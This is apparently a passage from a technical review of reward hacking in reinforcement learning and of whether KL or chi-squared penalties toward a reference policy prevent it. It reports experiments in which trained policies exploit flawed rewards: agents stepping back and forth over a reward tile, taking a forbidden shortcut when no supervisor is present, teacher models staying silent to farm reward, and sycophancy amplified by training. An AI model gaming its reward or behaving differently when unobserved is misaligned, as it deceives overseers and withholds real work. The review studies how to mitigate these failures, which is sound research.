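| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
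| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −1.25 | −48.9 | −11.73 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 | – | 9.17 |
| χ² penalty on states only | −2.18 | −54.7 | −10.68 | – | 9.07 |
| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | – | 8.54 |

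Without a penalty, every policy ended up far below its reference. Laidlaw and colleagues had tuned the training settings to cause this collapse, so that the penalties would have something to prevent. With a well-chosen weight, every penalty prevented it, but the penalties differed in how far they let the policy improve on its reference.

In traffic control, training on the true reward gained 1.35 over the reference. The KL penalty on actions recovered 70% of that gain, and the χ² penalty on states and actions recovered 84%. For insulin dosing, the KL penalty recovered none of the gain and the χ² penalty recovered 86%. In the pandemic simulator, no penalty recovered much. The χ² penalty recovered only 11% of the gain, probably because the best strategies differ greatly from those in the reference.

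Penalties on actions and on occupancy measures coincide when a model gives one answer to one prompt, so the language model experiment compares only KL and χ². Their best results, 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for χ², differ by less than the spread between runs. The χ² penalty was easier to tune, though, since it beat the reference at five weights spanning a hundredfold range, while the KL penalty did so at only two neighbouring weights. Laidlaw and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini to compare answers from the trained models with answers from the reference. At the best weights, the median win rates were 52.8% for χ² and 51.5% for KL, but one of the five KL runs hacked its reward and won only 12% of comparisons.

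The experiments change both the behaviour that the penalty measures and the divergence, and the intermediate rows separate the two effects. For insulin, moving the KL penalty from actions to states and actions raised the true reward by 24.5, and switching from KL to χ² added only 1.3. In the gridworld, the first change added 0.5 and the switch to χ² added another 2.3. Constraining visited states therefore has a clear advantage for insulin dosing, while most of the improvement in the gridworld also needed χ².

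The constraint in the states-only row is the closest to a motion prior, and its results are mixed. It gave the best χ² result in the pandemic simulator, but in traffic it barely improved on the reference and did worse than a KL penalty on actions. Laidlaw and colleagues do not explain this. A state in which a car is about to merge may look ordinary whether or not the car then brakes, so a constraint that ignores actions may miss the difference.

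### How insulin doses add up

In the insulin environment, the policy observes a history of glucose levels and doses and chooses the next dose. Slightly smaller doses kept the policy's actions close to the reference's but harmed the patient. The harm builds up because glucose depends on all the recent doses together.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried 14 weights for the KL penalty on actions, from 0.00003 to 0.6, and no weight brought the policy's score above the reference's −72.6. The policy scored −154.5 at a weight of 0.006 and −84.1 at 0.015. A small weight lets the doses drift, and a large one limits useful changes in dosing as well as harmful ones. The penalty on states and actions depends on the patient's glucose levels too, so the policy can change its doses as long as glucose stays in a range that the reference also produces.

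Even this constraint's performance depends on its weight. At a λ of 0.05, one standard deviation of the proxy, the χ² penalty on states and actions gave −113.3, worse than the reference. The theorem rules out a loss at that weight for any positive correlation, but it applies to the exact optimum with exact divergences. The experiment estimated the divergence, and its policy was still learning. Either could explain the failure.

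### Choosing the weight without the true reward

The results table reports each method at its best weight, which Laidlaw and colleagues identified by measuring the true reward, something a designer could not do. They tested a wider range of weights for KL penalties than for χ² penalties, so this selection does not obviously favour χ².

The theory helps with choosing the penalty weight. For the χ² penalty on states and actions, the best weight was 0.2 standard deviations of the proxy in traffic, insulin dosing and the gridworld. In the pandemic simulator, that weight gave −12.18, about level with the reference. Using 0.2 throughout would have avoided reward hacking in all four environments. In the same units, the best weight for the KL penalty on actions ranged from 0.32 in the gridworld to 6 in insulin dosing, so the best value in one environment was little guide to the best value in another.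 However, a weight of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98, and there is no reason to expect every proxy to be that good.

### When no weight works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, argue that a suitable penalty weight often does not exist. If the best policy behaves very differently from the reference, a penalty strong enough to suppress the exploit will also suppress the improvement.

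They tested this with three policies in each of four gridworlds. The frozen policy learned in a version of the gridworld without the exploit and then stopped learning. It serves as the reference. The hacking policy learned from the flawed reward, and the good policy learned from the true reward. The penalty has to rank the good policy above the other two. Let $J_F$, $J_H$ and $J_G$ be the proxy rewards of the frozen, hacking and good policies, and let $D_H$ and $D_G$ be the divergences of the last two from the frozen policy. If the hacking policy is further from the frozen one than the good policy is, the weight must satisfy

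$$\frac{J_H-J_G}{D_H-D_G}<\lambda<\frac{J_G-J_F}{D_G}$$

For a KL penalty to favor the good policy, the exploit must therefore earn less proxy reward per extra unit of divergence than the good policy does. Suppose the good policy earns 2 more than the frozen policy at a divergence of 1, and the exploit earns 6 more than the good policy at a divergence of 3. The penalty weight would have to be above 3 to make the good policy beat the exploit, and below 2 to make it beat the frozen policy. No weight can work if the exploit earns more than the good policy and is closer to the frozen policy.

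The table shows the percentage of ten runs in which some weight gave the right ranking. The policies chose actions either in proportion to their estimated value (softmax) or by taking the best action with 5% randomness.

| Action choice and divergence | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, χ² (square root) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
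| 5% random, χ² (square root) | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 5% random, KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In nine of the sixteen combinations, no weight worked in any run. A designer would have an even harder time, because the weight that works may differ between runs.

Opryshko and colleagues ranked already trained policies and did not train any with the penalty. Training with a penalty can produce a policy between the frozen one and the good one, which would improve on the reference without being the best possible. Their result shows that a penalty may be unable to select the best policy, but not that it cannot prevent hacking or produce any improvement.

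The reference policy also matters a great deal. Both teams used a tomato-watering gridworld, and Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² penalty did very well there. Their reference policy was trained on the true reward and then had some random actions added, so it was close to the best policy. Opryshko and colleagues used a frozen policy trained in a simplified world. The two gridworlds also differ in some details, but the difference in reference policies probably explains much of the disagreement.

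The objection also applies to KL penalties on actions, since the inequality holds whichever divergence $D$ measures. It is a general limit on anchoring, so it gives no reason to prefer either constraint. Liu, Sun and Zheng's method predates the objection and so does not answer it. Laidlaw and colleagues had already conceded part of the point by giving examples of environments where the guaranteed gain cannot exceed zero.

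### Language model agents over many turns

A penalty on actions should differ from a penalty on visited states when a language model acts over many steps, if the state is something in the outside world. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained such agents but did not compare the two penalties. They turned gridworlds into text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to choose one move at a time, for up to 50 moves. Every run used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01.

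In one gridworld, Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track but earns reward for stepping onto arrow tiles. The 7B and 14B models learned to step back and forth over a single tile. Their proxy reward rose to about 22, while their true reward ended near 0, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps. In another gridworld, the 14B model took a forbidden shortcut whenever no supervisor was present, so its proxy reward reached about 40 while its true reward was about 25. Adding an entropy bonus of 0.01 made no difference, and a bonus of 0.1 made the output incoherent.

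The KL penalty at this weight did not prevent the exploits. Çağatan and Zhao did not vary or remove the penalty, so its effect is unknown. The reference policy was also poor. Before training, the 14B model's true reward on Boat Race was about −29, lower than the exploiting policy's, so the exploiting policy was not reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' strict definition, although it clearly exploited the reward. A penalty on visited states would have had to use the same reference, and staying near the positions that an incompetent agent visits might not have helped.

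Training on longer conversations does not remove exploits by itself either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training a model in conversations with a simulated user, with a reward model scoring every reply. The policy still learned tricks such as asking several questions in one reply. Some of these tricks were the same ones it had learned from single replies.

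### What a matched locomotion test would need

A direct comparison on a walking body would need a flawed task reward with a known exploit, ideally one that earns far more than an ordinary gait, and a withheld measure such as energy use or human ratings. Opryshko and colleagues have built rewards close to this for two simulated bodies. In their version of the four-legged Ant, a faulty sensor adds a bonus for hitting the ground hard while moving forward. In HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner, a similar bonus rewards keeping the front low at high speed. They used these rewards to test their own method, which leaves out training experiences predicted to lead to worse behaviour, and did not try anchoring. A test of motion priors would need a comparable exploit on a humanoid, for which human recordings exist.

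Both constraints would have to use the same recordings. For the KL penalty, this would require training a reference policy to track the clips, and that policy's quirks would affect only the KL penalty. An extra run in which the discriminator compares the body's movement with the tracking policy's movement, instead of with the clips, would show how much converting the clips into a policy matters.

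The runs should cover KL and χ² penalties on both actions and visited states, as well as AMP's style reward, all with the same starting positions and physics settings. Each penalty needs testing across a full range of weights, with results reported at every weight or the weight chosen without using the withheld measure. At least one task should require movement that the recordings lack, such as running when they show only walking. Otherwise the test would favour whichever constraint stays closest to the recordings.

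## Why can a policy stay close to the reference and still exploit the proxy?

A small KL divergence means that, on average, the policy's behavior would not be very surprising coming from the reference. It does not limit how much reward the policy can earn from rare, surprising actions, or guarantee that the reference behaves well. An exploit can fit within a small divergence if the proxy reward has rare but enormous errors, if the reference assigns some probability to things no person would do, or if the exploit is already part of the reference's behavior. Researchers have proved that the first two can defeat a KL penalty in principle, but there is little evidence that they do so in practice. Examples of the third are much easier to find, at least in language models.

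### Rare, extreme errors in the reward

Suppose that one answer in 100 million contains something that makes the reward model overrate it by more than 10,000 points. The reference almost never writes such an answer. Now suppose a policy writes one 1% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference. Its average proxy reward rises by at least 100 points. Its divergence from the reference is

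$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-8}}+0.99\,\ln 0.99\approx 0.138-0.010\approx 0.13\text{ nats}$$

With a β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.013 points. The other 99% of the answers are no better than before, so the true reward has not improved.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that such policies exist whenever the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) A heavy tail means that the probability of exceeding a value $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

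$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0$$

If the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail and a finite mean under the reference policy, then for any target $M$ and any limit ε > 0, some policy earns an average proxy reward above $M$ with a KL divergence from the reference below ε.

The proof constructs the policy by picking a high threshold $t$ and raising the total probability of rewards above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward, because $c/t$ times $t$ is $c$. The divergence is at most about $(c/t)\ln[1/\Pr(X>t)]$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ rises. With a light tail, such as an exponential one, the logarithm grows at least in proportion to $t$, so the divergence doesn't shrink.

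The table shows the divergence needed to add at least 100 points. The heavy tail has $\Pr(X>t)=1/t^2$, as in the example above, and the light tail has $\Pr(X>t)=e^{-t}$.

| Threshold t | Share of answers above it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) | χ², heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.06 | 99.7 | about 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.13 | 99.9 | about 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.015 | 100 | about 10,000 |
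| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 100 | about 10,000 |

With the light tail, each extra point of average reward requires about one nat of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, for light tails, limiting the divergence also limits the gain in reward, and that the gain falls to zero as the limit does. They also note that the weakness comes from the KL divergence itself, so applying the penalty to visited states instead of actions would not remove it.

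The χ² divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend does better in this example because it stays at about 10,000 in every row, but it too would shrink for heavier tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a related result for Rényi divergences, a family that includes a rescaled version of χ². A fixed limit on such a divergence prevents unlimited inflation of the proxy for some heavy tails, but not for tails as heavy as the table's.

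These theorems show that a bad policy exists within the limit, but training may not find it. With a heavy enough tail, the constant $Z$ is infinite, so the closed-form optimum doesn't exist and the result depends on the path training takes. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the divergence would more likely both grow, so the true reward could still improve. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues' did. Once the proxy reward is large, such a policy can raise it further by making its exploits more extreme, and it can stay at the target by letting the quality of its ordinary answers decline.

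Rare answers are also hard to find in practice, because training reinforces only the answers that the policy samples. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁸ turns up about once in 100 million samples, so a policy would need a series of easier, partly rewarded steps to reach it.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked roughly normal, which implies a light tail. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but a language model would almost never write random tokens.

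A sample of 16,000 texts is too small to reliably reveal an error that occurs once in 100 million, so they also ran an optimiser to search for token strings with high scores. The best string it found scored about 2.2, only a few points above Llama's ordinary text, and Llama's probability of writing it was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. With the same divergence, a policy could instead write only answers that rank in the top one in 600,000 by reward.

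This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the search on newer reward models or on the language models that now often serve as judges. The later theory assumes the shape of the tail.

Light-tailed error does not make a reward safe either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. But Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall in practice. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in reward models are not independent of quality, so overrated answers tend to be bad.

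They give a small example in which the proxy can be exploited just because its error depends on true quality. True quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact except for answers within one standard deviation of average, where it has a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. An answer can reach a proxy score of 6 by truly being that good, which happens about once in a billion answers, or by being mediocre and overrated by about 6, which happens about once in a thousand. Selecting for very high scores therefore yields almost only mediocre answers.

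*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches similar conclusions about optimising a measure that differs from the goal by a small error. If the error is independent of the goal and normally distributed, optimising the measure does little harm. If the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. If the tail of the error depends on the value of the goal, optimisation can do unlimited harm.

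The motion-prior experiments used bounded task rewards, which rule out this kind of exploit. When a reward runs from 0 to 1, changing 1% of the behaviour changes the average by at most 0.01. Pinsker's inequality limits the gain at a given KL divergence to the square root of half that divergence, so a policy at 0.13 nats could gain at most about 0.25, compared with 100 or more in the heavy-tailed example. A language model's reward can be bounded too, and Kwa and colleagues recommend this where it does not distort the goal. It would distort the goal of a stock-trading agent, which would stop avoiding very large losses. But a bound removes only the danger of extreme errors: Liu and colleagues' judge could give no more than 9 points, and their policies still exploited it.

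### A reference that only predicts people

A designer wants a policy to behave much like people they trust, but the available reference is a network that learned to predict those people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy can stay close to this network without staying close to the people.

Suppose a trusted person never does some harmful thing, and a predictor trained on their behaviour gives it a probability of 0.5%. The predictor is very good by the usual measure, since the person's divergence from it is only 0.005 nats. A policy that copies the predictor does the harmful thing 0.5% of the time, so it has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the person. Supervised training keeps the person's divergence from the predictor small, and the KL penalty controls the policy's divergence from the predictor,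 but neither controls the policy's divergence from the person.

Cohen and colleagues explain why a careful Bayesian predictor would not give the harmful act a probability of zero, though a predictor could in principle learn to do so. A Bayesian predictor keeps many hypotheses about how the person behaves, weights each by how well it has predicted so far, and averages their predictions. Suppose one hypothesis is that a teacher always answers her students, and another is that she answers them until some event that has never happened yet, and after that says nothing. Both have predicted equally well. The second gets less weight because it is more complicated, but its weight never drops to zero.

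To measure complexity, they use the length of the shortest computer program that expresses a hypothesis. Each extra bit of program halves the starting weight. If the strange hypothesis needs Δ more bits than the ordinary one, its weight is $2^{-\Delta}$ times as large. The predictor's probability for any sequence of actions is then at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the strange hypothesis gives it. A policy that follows the strange hypothesis therefore has a divergence from the predictor of at most about

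$$\Delta\ln 2\text{ nats}$$

over its entire future. With 30 extra bits, the total is 20.8 nats, whether the policy acts ten times or ten million times.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem applies this to a policy that maximises a flawed reward. Such a policy can wait for an event that has never occurred in the data, then do whatever earns the most reward. The extra program has to recognise the event, compute the reward and search for the best actions, which may not take many bits. More training data affects the limit only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complicated to describe, and they prove that the complexity of these events grows extremely slowly.

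As with the crouching robot in the earlier example, the penalty applies only once, so averages per token are misleading. A total divergence of 20.8 nats over 10,000 tokens is only 0.002 nats per token, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total instead.

The paper proves that a limit on total variation distance, a measure of the largest difference in probability, would be worse than a KL limit. Under a total variation limit, only the actions that earn the most reward become more likely, even if the reference is the trusted person. The paper therefore doesn't conclude that KL is a worse choice than other divergences.

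### The teacher who says nothing

To test the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral, an open-weight language model trained only to predict text, played the student and was also the teacher's reference policy. A classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

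They could not find a fixed KL penalty that worked. With a small penalty, the policy found a rewarding strategy and the penalty no longer mattered. With a large one, the policy learned nothing. They therefore built a network whose total divergence from the reference over an episode could not exceed a set budget. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because its policy had learned much less than the others.

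The policies, which played the teacher, learned to say nothing. When the teacher's turn was empty, the student's reply was often empty too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Because empty turns use few tokens, more replies fit into an episode, each with its own reward. The policies with the larger KL budget also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. They used most of the budget in the first few turns. After that, silence was the likely continuation under Mixtral, so the policy could stay silent with almost no further divergence. The policies with a budget of 10 nats only partly learned to stay silent.

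A divergence of 10 nats allows a policy to do in every episode what the reference does in about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the policies were further from real teachers than from Mixtral.

GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the untrained model better than the 20-nat policies in 89% of pairs and better than the 10-nat policies in 85%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

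The reward in this experiment was bounded, so extreme reward errors cannot explain the result. But the experiment supports only part of the theory, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Mixtral is not a Bayesian predictor, and the policy did not wait for an unprecedented event. Silence happened to be both simple and highly rewarded in this setting, so the experiment does not show that the best policies are generally simple. Mixtral may also have given continued silence probability because web text contains long runs of blank lines and broken transcripts, rather than out of caution. Most developers would use a model fine-tuned on example conversations as the reference, and that model might give an unresponsive teacher much less probability than Mixtral did.

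### Asking for help instead of guessing

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Their reference would use the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to an action, instead of the average over hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses about the teacher are equally plausible, and one assigns silence a probability of 0 and the other 2%. The ordinary predictor assigns silence 1%, but the cautious reference assigns it 0, so any policy with a finite divergence from the cautious reference never stays silent.

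When the hypotheses disagree, the cautious predictor's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the policy should sometimes decline to act and ask a person for help. If one of the plausible hypotheses correctly describes the trusted person, the cautious predictor never gives an action more probability than that person would. The policy's divergence from the predictor is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting its divergence from the predictor also limits its divergence from the person. Earlier work by the same group shows that the requests for help become rarer over time.

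The proposal has no practical version yet, because nobody knows how to compute the cautious predictor for a large model. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to approximate it with a handful of separately trained models where a mistake could be catastrophic, because these may all miss the same possibility. The policy would also need people on call to answer its questions, and a reference that forbids everything a person might never do would forbid some good superhuman strategies. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation and describe their aim as performance that is decently superhuman without being catastrophic.

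Mu and colleagues found that freezing a motion prior's discriminator causes a similar problem, because nothing then corrects its scores for movements it overrates. A KL reference usually stays fixed too, so if it assigns too much probability to silence, the error remains for the whole run.

### Exploits that the reference already contains

A penalty on departures from the reference gives little protection against exploits that are common in the reference. A motion prior discourages foot vibration because recorded walkers don't do it, but human text contains flattery, padding and answers written to pass a test, so a KL penalty does less to prevent them.

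Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much a KL-penalised policy amplifies such a habit. (Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.) Let $p$ be the share of the reference's answers to a given prompt that agree with a user's false belief. Under the best policy for a penalty of weight β, this share changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1-m_0)$$

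where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the same average over its other answers. Sycophancy grows if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes the change small when the reference almost never agrees, or almost always does.

Suppose the proxy reward is 0.2 higher for every agreeing answer than for every other answer, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy under the KL penalty then multiplies the reference's odds of agreeing by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

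| Share of agreeing answers in the reference | Share after training | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence if the policy always agreed (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.01 | 6.9 |
| 5% | 28% | 0.28 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 76% | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 92% | 0.26 | 0.5 |

If the reference agrees with the user 60% of the time, a policy can agree 92% of the time with a KL divergence of about a quarter of a nat. The KL penalty also makes the habit harder to correct. If the reference flatters in 75% of its answers, raising this to 95% gives a divergence of 0.14 nats, while lowering it to 20% gives 0.67. A reward that correctly discouraged flattery would have to overcome the larger penalty.

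Sycophancy may grow even if agreeing answers get lower rewards on average. When β is small, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can dominate $m_1$, so a policy may become less sycophantic under a strong penalty and more sycophantic under a weak one. Shapira and colleagues report that learned rewards often favour agreement and that this shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. They correct for this by subtracting a calculated penalty for agreement from the reward, which requires knowing in advance that agreement is the flaw.

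### How often reference models flatter

Much depends, then, on how often reference models flatter before reward training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured this in three open models whose developers had released a copy after every stage of training. They used three tests:

- **Giving up a correct answer.** The model answers a mathematical or medical question, and the user then objects, with increasingly elaborate arguments. The score is how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
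- **Matching opinions.** The user describes their background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often the model picks the user's side.
- **Social flattery.** The user asks for advice or describes a conflict. The score averages how often the model offers emotional validation, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

The table gives the scores in percent. The fine-tuned model is the usual choice of reference.

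| Test | Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Same | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Same | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Matching opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Same | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Same | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
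| Social flattery | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Same | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Same | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The fine-tuned models scored between 51% and 92%. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. A KL penalty toward any of these fine-tuned models would keep the policy close to a model that already gives flattering answers often.

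The 72% score is less striking than it looks, because a model that ignored the user's beliefs would still match them about half the time in a two-way choice. Validating someone's feelings is also often the right response. The scores also depend on the judgments of other language models. The developers trained on preferences with methods that use no separate reward model, so the small changes at that stage do not show how much a long training run against a reward model would add.

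Fine-tuning adds to the flattery that models learn from human writing. Pretrained models, which had learned from large bodies of text, scored between 41% and 53% on social flattery, and fine-tuning on example conversations added 27 to 35 points. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which 11 language models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did. Yang and colleagues also estimated how strongly each training dataset activates the internal pattern associated with sycophancy in each model. For all three models, the four datasets with the highest scores were fine-tuning datasets. They treat this as suggestive, since a high score does not prove that a dataset caused the behaviour.

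Earlier findings about sycophancy in pretrained models conflict. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes one study that found it and another that could not reproduce the result in OpenAI's pretrained models. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which pretrained models rarely gave up a correct answer when the user merely challenged it, but models did so after later training. In Yang and colleagues' study, users also offered arguments and citations, which may explain why the pretrained models gave in so often. Most of the disagreement is about pretrained models, so it matters less for KL penalties toward fine-tuned ones.

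After preference training, Olmo 3 went through a stage that rewarded answers a program could check, and its score for matching users' opinions rose by nearly 12 points. The Olmo 3 paper reports omitting the KL penalty in this stage. Nobody ran the same stage with a penalty, so its effect is unknown, but the rise shows that flattery can also grow when the reward is for checkable answers.

### Exploits that are rare at the start

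Some exploits spread during training even though the starting model hardly uses them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* tracked 20 unwanted patterns in counselling replies, including multi-part questions. The starting model had already been post-trained and then fine-tuned for clinical work. Training it on the reward model alone almost tripled the average number of patterns per reply, to more than four. The share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. In a separate creative-writing run, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

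A KL penalty would not necessarily have stopped the "Okay" habit. If the starting model opened one reply in a thousand that way, raising the share to 60% would add only about 3.5 nats per reply, well below the 9.2 nats reached by Xu and colleagues' penalised summariser. A verbal habit adds little KL because the answer diverges from the reference only in the few tokens where the habit appears. The training loss did include a KL term from the Kimi models' recipe, but such a term does not necessarily measure divergence from the starting model.

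Evidence about answers written to pass a test is thinner. In the closest case here, the text gridworlds of Çağatan and Zhao, Qwen2.5 models did badly on both the proxy and the true reward before reinforcement learning. A gap between the two appeared only during training, so the exploit was not already a habit of these reference models. Larger models did exploit the gridworlds without training on them. In the absent-supervisor gridworld, four models, including GPT-5-mini, earned between 15 and 28 on the proxy and between 0.4 and 13 on the true reward. But their developers had probably already trained them with reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the prompts did not state the goal. In the Boat Race gridworld, telling one of the models to complete laps raised its true reward from −9 to 22.

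The Boat Race exploit also consists entirely of ordinary moves. Any reference policy steps onto tiles and back, and only repeating this endlessly is unusual. If the reference chose uniformly among four moves, always making one particular move would add only 1.39 nats of KL divergence per step.

### A body that holds still

Something similar happened with recorded human movement when Peng and colleagues removed the joint velocities from the discriminator's input in the test mentioned earlier. The character tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground instead of rolling. The two-second clip it was imitating contains no motionless body, but a rolling body passes through curled poses on the ground, so at each instant the held pose may have looked like part of the roll. The rule that ends an episode when the body touches the ground was switched off for rolling, so nothing else discouraged the pose.

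The discriminator compares two poses only a thirtieth of a second apart, so a joint turning at 3 radians per second moves 0.1 radians between them, which is a small difference for a network to detect. The velocity feature differs by 3 radians per second between that joint and a still one.

An ideal discriminator would have given no style reward for holding still, which exactly matches none of the clip's roughly 60 transitions. Even a policy that constantly repeated one of those transitions would use it about 60 times as often as the recording does, and would earn a style reward of only 0.03 under the earlier formula. The real network evidently gave the still pose more. With the velocities included, the character learned to roll, with an average position error of 8.8 centimetres, compared with 7.2 for a policy that tracked the clip frame by frame.
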